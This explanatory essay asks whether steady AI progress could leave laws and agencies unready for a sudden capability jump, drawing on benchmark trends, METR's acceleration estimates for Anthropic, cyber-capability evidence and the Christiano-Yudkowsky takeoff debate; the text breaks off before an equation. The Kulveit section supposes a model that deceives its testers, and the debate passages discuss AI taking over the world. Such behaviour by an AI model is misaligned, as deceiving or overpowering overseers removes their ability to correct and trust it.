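# Could smooth early AI progress leave governance less prepared for a sudden change?

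## What does it mean to say that smooth progress could leave governance unprepared?

AI governance is the laws, public agencies, company rules and emergency plans that people use to steer artificial intelligence (AI) and limit its harms. Much of it took shape in the 2020s, while companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released a series of general-purpose models that could write, program, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Each model was generally somewhat better than the last, and severe harm was rare. One worry is that people who have watched AI improve steadily will build institutions that can handle only steady progress. If AI then made several years' worth of progress in a few months, those institutions could fail when people most needed them.

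The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Lawmakers have tended to use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. California's Senate Bill 53 sets it at 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids fixed numbers because the boundary moves. For example, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including ones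 that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

A model generation is a newly trained model, or family of models, that replaces its predecessor at the top of a developer's range. Generations have no fixed length. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that four leading developers each released a major model within 25 days in late 2025. Progress is smooth if each new model is about as far ahead of the last as the earlier trend predicts. A discontinuity, or jump, is a sudden advance that would have taken years on the earlier trend.

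*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several governance tools: thresholds, licences, mandatory evaluations, incident reporting and developers' own scaling policies. Scaling policies, also called frontier safety frameworks, are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Many of their clauses are if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated protections in place if a model shows a stated capability. Emergency plans settle in advance who acts, and with what powers, when something goes wrong. Some parts of governance can change faster than others, since a company can rewrite its policy in a week but a parliament usually can't rewrite a statute that quickly.

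### Fast is not the same as sudden

Speed and continuity are separate properties. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the researcher Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, compares fast, continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps in height but is still too steep to ski down safely. In Davidson's model, AI goes from 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with no discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses guns as a gentler example. They developed roughly continuously from the arquebus to the musket and the rifle, but progress became much faster during the industrial revolution. Heavier-than-air flight went from impossible to possible in a short time, partly because few people were working on it and partly because there is little middle ground between not flying and flying.

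The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit described the distinction using two cliffs. One is a true step, where the line jumps from one level to another with nothing between. The other is a very steep slope, which looks identical from far away but has intermediate systems along it. For instance, a model might begin to deceive its testers but do it badly, and people could study it before they face a competent one. With a true step, they would have no such system to study. Kulveit's point was about the technical work of making AI safe, and it applies only partly to governance, because an intermediate system helps a regulator only if it lasts long enough for the regulator to act.

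The debate about speed has mostly concerned takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs as slow if they last decades or centuries, moderate if they last months or years, and fast if they last minutes to days. In 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher who expects a slow takeoff, proposed an economic definition. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins (and, likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one). AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) presents this definition alongside Bostrom's. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve fast growth, since doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, while output growing at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to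 double.

AI Impacts also checked whether the world economy had ever failed the test by doubling over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore have almost no precedent, although estimates of prehistoric output rest on little evidence. His definition also has a weakness as a warning sign. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI improves steadily but remains too small a part of the whole to affect total output until just before it becomes transformative, so output rises suddenly. A finance ministry that waited for the four-year doubling as its signal could therefore act too late.

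### One curve against two axes

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on whether it is plotted against time or research effort. Suppose a developer's models gain ten points on a broad test of ability each time the total research effort behind them doubles. The total doubles once a year while people do the research, then five times in the fifth year, when the models take over most of the work. The gain per doubling stays the same, but the gain per year jumps from ten points to fifty.

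| End of year | Total research effort (researcher-years) | Doublings in the year | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 | 110 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1 | 120 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 1 | 130 |
| 5 | 256,000 | 5 | 180 |

The score rises in a straight line when plotted against doublings of effort. Over time, it rises ten points a year at first and fifty points a year later. Even the faster rise is gradual, with effort doubling about every ten weeks and intermediate models appearing throughout. But a law that takes two years from first draft to enforcement used to arrive 20 points behind the models, while one begun at the end of year four is already 50 points behind after one year.

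Google DeepMind also takes the possibility of sudden change seriously. Its safety plans, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assume that general AI ability will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. They explicitly do not assume that it will rise smoothly over calendar time, because automated research could produce a large jump in a short period while staying on trend relative to effort. The plans can absorb surprises, provided these are not too large, too frequent or too general. The paper adds that if AI also does much of the safety work, preparation would also look closer to trend when measured by labour spent. That seems a fair answer for a laboratory, which can use its own models for testing, but a weaker one for a parliament, because hearings, votes and court cases run at human speed.

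If the feedback loop in the example compresses years of progress into months or less, it is an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for the mathematical extreme in which ability becomes infinite in finite time, but governance would be in trouble well before that.

AI's abilities can jump without a matching jump in its effects on the world. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. Software spreads faster, but Cunningham and colleagues raise another possibility, that AI might improve quickly at the narrow task of improving algorithms without improving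 as much at the broader tasks on which the economy depends. Which jump matters depends on the institution. Labour policymakers can track effects, but an agency concerned with cyberattacks has to track ability, since a dangerous capability can do damage before many people use it.

Customers and most officials will encounter only released models, so they may see a sudden jump where a company's staff saw gradual progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026, charted Anthropic's record of pretraining loss and included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 described the November model as a marked leap in overall ability over Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Anthropic's staff could follow the models in between. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses text before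 the later training that teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions, so a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out a jump in what finished models can do.

Companies and critics both regard this gap as a problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories, and gives figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and where the computing power goes. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who think AI's power is growing faster than people's ability to control it. To close the gap, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that no company may use a model to build its successor until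 the public has had it for at least 90 days.

### The claim in five steps

The claim that smooth progress could leave governance unprepared depends on five linked propositions. Each could be false, and the evidence relevant to each is different.

1. Early progress is smooth and mostly harmless. It leaves a calm record, meaning a run of years or model generations without severe harm or surprise. Large departures from trend on broad measures of ability would refute this, and so would severe harm that has already happened. Some cases will be hard to call. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index, a single number combined from many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, which one person may call a bend in a smooth curve and another a break.

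2. Institutions learn from that record. They fit their thresholds, staffing and review dates to the pace they have seen, and may count a near miss (an event that could have been a disaster and was not, through luck or through defences) as proof that all is well. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that the choice between seeing AI as continuity and seeing it as rupture shapes how societies design institutions, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that governance systems do assume gradual, predictable advances. An assertion is not a survey of statutes. Institutions that turned out to plan from forecasts or worst cases, whatever the recent past looked like, would refute this step.

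3. Later progress can break from the record. A true step is not necessary; a slope that is steep against the calendar will do. To refute this, someone would have to show that shortages of computing power, data or ideas will hold progress near its old pace. The evidence is unsettled, and Cunningham and colleagues judge the feedback loop in AI research too weak to sustain itself at present but getting stronger. Planners call a situation like this deep uncertainty: experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes that matter.

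4. Preparation takes longer than the warning lasts. The warning starts when somebody with the power to act can see the change, which may be months after a company's staff first saw it. Against that, major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes. Even that series has struggled to keep up: its 2025 edition needed two updates before the year was out. Early and visible signs would refute the step. So would plans that officials can carry out quickly, such as the contingency plans Sarma and colleagues recommend, with triggers like an AI system completing a multiweek software project on its own.

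5. The result is worse preparation than another path would have given. Evidence that institutions on a rougher path end up no readier, or less ready, would refute this even if everything before it were true.

An argument with this many steps is easy to overrate because each step sounds reasonable. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and the steps were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about one in three. The steps are not independent, because a company that hides its models makes outsiders more likely to see both a sharp break and a short warning. The figure is therefore only a reason not to accept the argument too easily.

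The last step, which people most often leave out, is to specify what "less prepared" is being compared with. The comparison has to be between two histories that reach the same dangerous capability at about the same date, one by even steps and one with jolts along the way. A jolt might be a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger is real. The dates have to match because if the rougher history reached the capability ten years later, any advantage in preparation might come from the extra time. Smooth progress has not left officials less prepared than they used to be, since officials in 2026 know far more about AI than officials did in 2020. Comparing them with an ideal government doesn't help either, because real governments fall short of it on every path.

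Any complacency that smooth progress causes should be weighed against its benefits. One benefit is that it suits iterative deployment, in which developers release each model and learn from its use before building the next. This works best when the next model is not too different. Better preparation also does not necessarily mean a better outcome, because people on the rougher path have already been harmed by the event that warned them.

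## Has AI progress been smooth so far?

Most discussion of whether AI has improved smoothly focuses on two charts. One shows Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). The other shows the time horizon, a measure devised by the testing organisation METR. It rates a model's ability by the length of task the model can handle. The way each measure works can make progress look smoother or rougher than it was.

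### How the two measures work

A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, can't track AI progress for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones score near the maximum. The ECI avoids this problem by linking benchmarks through the models they have in common. Suppose an old model and a middling model were tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling model and a new one were tested on a hard benchmark. The middling model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so a statistician can place the old and new models on one scale even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

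Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index of the same kind. Each model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a slope a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty is right half the time. If a is 1, a model two units above the difficulty is right 88 percent of the time, and a model two units below it is right 12 percent of the time. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results at once, then sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

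An index like this covers only what benchmarks test, which is mostly work that a computer can mark. Because it is an average, it can also look smooth while many individual skills change suddenly. If twenty skills each went from nothing to mastery in a different month, their average would rise gradually over twenty months.

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and explains the current version in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a task, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success.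 It does not measure how long the AI works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also does not guarantee a result on any particular task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

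The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are tidier than most jobs because each is self-contained and has a clear test of success. The people METR timed had never seen the project before, so the models should be compared with a new freelancer, not an experienced employee. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that in the original data no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but METR still finds that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

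METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that the check did not test.

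Equal multiples on the chart may also represent unequal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If that is right, growth on the chart between about 2 and 30 minutes required relatively little improvement in the models, and equally fast growth since then reflects a larger improvement.

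### Smooth averages and jumpy tasks

The idea that AI improves predictably predates both charts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a regular curve as computing power, data and model size grow. Broad test scores were also fairly regular. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI used smaller models to forecast the scores of models trained with ten times the computing power. His forecasts missed by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of hard tasks, and by about 18 for individual tasks.

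Performance on some individual tasks improved far more erratically than that. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., Anthropic, 2022) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit addition right less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got it right 8 percent of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 percent. Researchers call an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The jump in addition looks sudden partly because OpenAI trained no model in that family between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

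*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University, argues that an all-or-nothing score can make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If the chance of getting each step right is p, the chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

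| Model | One step right | All ten steps right | At least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% | 6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% | 25% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% | 68% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% | 99% |
| F | 98% | 81.7% | over 99% |

Accuracy on single steps rises by about the same amount from each model to the next. A tester who recorded only complete successes would see almost none from models A to C and then a steep rise from D to F. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tasks appeared under just two strict scoring rules. When they gave GPT-3's arithmetic partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

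This doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain point, even when performance was measured with a graded score.

The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters. An attacker who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to break into a computer network generally still fails. As the last column of the table shows, an attacker who can try ten times without penalty needs only model D to have a better-than-even chance of success, although a tester who runs model D once will most likely see it fail. Someone tracking the individual steps could have predicted this, but only if they knew in advance which steps an attack needs.

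### A faster trend without a great leap, 2024 to 2025

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived in 2024. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the speed-up in its index since 2024 was a real change of pace. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

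On three of the four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and the mathematics index), a pair of straight lines predicted progress best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as steeply, so there was a one-off jump as well as a change of slope. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

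The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and the measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

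OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 was a good test of whether the new methods would produce a leap. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by then. He concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress that year had involved no very large jumps, despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs bigger than GPT-4's. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025 (about sixfold growth per year), compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer record (a bit over threefold per year).

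### How big a jump was Claude Mythos Preview?

Progress in early 2026 looked less smooth. In January, when the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with a time horizon of about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and measured about 12 hours. Less than two months after making her forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She also cautioned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. METR had so few very long tasks left to test the model on that the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end would mean almost no improvement.

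Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. METR estimated an early version's time horizon at 16 hours or more, again with a wide interval, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. Either a modest advance or a very large one could therefore have produced this result.

Cybersecurity provided clearer evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a specialised version of the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some sceptics had said the two models were equally good. Epoch AI attributed part of the disagreement to tests of an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and part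 to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

The jump was mainly in exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. In one simulated network at the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. The score counts only complete attacks, so earlier models may have been getting steadily closer, but the result still marks when the complete attack became possible.

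Finding flaws is a different skill, and the evidence for a jump there is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that several AI scanners had reportedly already checked, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

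Seven months of progress arriving at once is serious for a security team. But even the upper end of Epoch AI's interval is well short of the several years' progress that would count as a jump here.

There was also a dispute about whether Mythos Preview was off trend in general ability. It could have been a single step, after which progress returns to its old slope, or an early point on a steeper slope. The difference matters for planning because a schedule that suited the old pace would work again after a step (with a later starting point) but would keep falling behind on a steeper slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could support the single-step reading, but argues that it fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, because they continue the steeper climb. So for most of 2026, people outside the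 company lacked the data that would have settled the question.

### METR's two reports of November 2026

METR had closer access to that data than any other outsider. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who reviewed internal records and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3.

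Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Another is that competitors tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

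That range is wide, and a value of 1.1 would leave little acceleration to explain. METR had other reasons for its conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers can therefore check only the weaker part of the case and have to trust METR on the rest. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80 percent of it.

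The estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts of fully automated AI research forward to 2027. If METR is right, Anthropic made as much progress in the year to October 2026 as it would have made in about two years at the old rate.

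METR's second report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concerned public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR now puts the doubling time for the horizon at 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update also added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

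Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, a normal part of its own staff's work, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgment, and neither has an answer key that a developer could use for reinforcement learning. These are only two tasks, but the results fit Epoch AI's suspicion that the acceleration is strongest on tasks that a computer can grade.

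### Do the charts describe real work?

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the charts mislead people about both the level and the pace of AI ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares them with internal data from two companies. OpenAI published figures on its researchers' use of coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Google released similar data with a Gemini model. Naam looked at the length of task an agent could complete 80 percent of the time. For the same models, the length he derived from benchmark scores was 33 times what OpenAI saw internally and 41 times what Google saw.

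The gap is wider still for the best model from any company. In Naam's reconstruction, that model has an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than one would predict from the charts.

Several things limit the comparison. Naam had to convert ECI scores into time horizons, so any error in the conversion carries over into his ratios. The horizon also depends heavily on the 80 percent success standard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so the internal horizon is a matter of hours if the standard is roughly 50 percent. The same agents failed 75 percent of the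 time on complex coding for inference (running finished models). Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has published less of it, so his figures can't directly test METR's estimate for that company.

His point about pace is still serious. Although four months of data from one company can't overturn a trend that goes back to 2019, they do suggest that reliability in messy work improves more slowly than success on tidy tests. If so, someone who judges AI by its usefulness at the office would see slower progress than someone who follows benchmarks. But the 80 percent figure understates what the tools can do for an attacker who can tolerate many failures.

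A more basic objection to all of these charts, including Naam's, is that ability has no natural scale. The Mohs scale has a similar problem because it ranks minerals only by which ones scratch which. Diamond is 10 and corundum is 9, but diamond is several times harder. A benchmark can likewise show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Stretching the top of the scale turns a steady climb into a leap, and compressing it hides an acceleration. Human working time looks like a more natural unit, but Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that it has the same problem.

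The objection weakens any claim that progress was exactly 1.9 times as fast, or that it was perfectly steady. It matters less for facts that depend only on order. If a new model can complete a simulated attack and no earlier model could, that is true on any scale. The number of months before a competitor's model catches up doesn't depend on the scale either. The objection partly applies to "seven months ahead of trend", because that figure depends on the trend being a straight line in the units Epoch AI chose.

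### Broad ability, narrow skills and the calendar

The evidence supports the view that AI's broad ability has improved smoothly from one release to the next. The strongest candidate for an exception is the arrival of reasoning models, when Epoch AI found a one-off jump, but no release on record clearly delivered several years of general progress at once. Progress did speed up around 2024, and it has probably sped up again since late 2025, at least on tasks that a computer can grade.

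Progress on narrow skills, from three-digit addition to exploit development, has been less smooth. A smooth general index is of limited use to an agency responsible for one danger, because the relevant skill may stay near zero for several model generations and then become usable within one. The first step of the claim is therefore weaker for a cybersecurity agency than for a ministry that monitors AI as a whole.

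The old pace has failed most clearly as a guide to timing. A law might need two years to take effect. In that time, the best model's time horizon would grow about 11-fold at the old pace of one doubling every 210 days, but about 100-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months.

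## Could smooth progress still give way to a sudden jump?

If METR is right, Anthropic may already be improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. A jump would be a much larger change, with several years of progress in a few months. AI safety researchers have debated that possibility since at least 2008, for most of that time with little to go on but analogies. They now also have some data, but not enough to settle the question.

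### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano argues that AI progress will be continuous because a poor version of a technology is easier to build than a good one. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and it will change the world almost as much. He also argues that if a company could raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that transformed the world without taking it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. With many companies looking for such profits, no single company should find a huge gain that all the others missed.

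Most technologies also consist of many small innovations and work tolerably well without some of them. Any one innovation may go abruptly from useless to working, but the whole improves gradually because the innovations arrive at different times. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes two kinds of exception. The first is a problem that hardly anyone is working on, where one team can make several breakthroughs in a row, as the Wright brothers did. The second is a technology that doesn't work at all until every part is in place. A nuclear chain reaction is like this, so progress on the bomb was sudden despite a huge research effort. AI is not a neglected field in 2026, so anyone who expects a jump has to argue that it is the second kind of exception.

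Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who was already defending the idea of a sudden takeoff in 2008, argues that smooth progress could still give way to a sudden jump. In an online exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he accepted that every powerful AI will have a precursor, but denied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. He pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have, yet haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Similarly, the reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but keeps growing if it is 1.001 times the size. He also argued that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, broke the trend in Go even though it contained little that was new.

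Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies are optimising for it directly. The traits a process optimises can change slowly while its side effects change very quickly. AlphaGo appeared when Go programming moved from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and even then he thought the jump was equivalent to only a few years of progress. If companies are already spending as much as they can, they have already made the easy improvements. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

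Yudkowsky's best point still holds. The existence of humans shows that a fairly small change in design can produce an ability that generalises very widely, whatever evolution was selecting for. Such a step is therefore possible, but we can't infer from this whether AI companies will come across one, or whether something useful but less general will come first.

The years since have mostly gone Christiano's way on the shape of progress. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, and eventually a large speed-up in programming well before anything more dramatic. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

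Yudkowsky better predicted the speed of progress. In forecasts published in 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. Models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The result is therefore better evidence that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress than that progress jumped.

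The dispute is also narrower than it looks. Christiano expects AI to double the speed of AI research, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. He calls this continuous because each system differs only a little from the one before, but a parliament would still find the change sudden.

### How often have other technologies jumped?

Analogies can support either side, so AI Impacts looked for a base rate of sudden jumps in technology. It started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many of them replies to questions it had posted online (AI Impacts, 2019). It picked out measurable trends, such as the height of the tallest building, and calculated how many years early each new record arrived. For example, if a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now stands at 800, it has made 100 years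 of progress in five years, so the new record is 95 years early.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends. The researchers judged that ten events clearly broke from at least one trend, putting it more than a century ahead of schedule. These events include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons, which put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, contained such a break.

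That figure is too high as a base rate for technology in general, because people had suggested these trends as likely to jump. AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8 percent of the technologies surveyed. Discontinuities were also rare over time, averaging about one per thousand years in each of AI Impacts' trends.

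The search's measure was too coarse for AI, though. It ignored jumps of less than ten years' progress, but a jump of several years in AI would be enough to disrupt regulation. The search counted chess programs as a smooth trend even though the best program of 2008 was four years ahead of schedule (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The only other AI trend was image recognition, which had just two years of earlier data. The search therefore provides little evidence about how often AI progress jumps by several years.

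Grace found that jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for all others. AI has shown a similar pattern so far, with narrow skills jumping more than general ability. Grace also found that in 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, but presents this as a quick finding that needs checking. If it holds, officials who see a jump should prepare for faster growth after it rather than a return to the old pace.

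### How AI research could feed on itself

Unlike ships and telegraph cables, AI may be able to do most of the work of improving itself. AI systems that can do research add to a company's research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that add to the workforce again. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years.

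The AI research workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use none of its computing power to serve customers.

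Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly research gets harder. Economists describe this with an equation:

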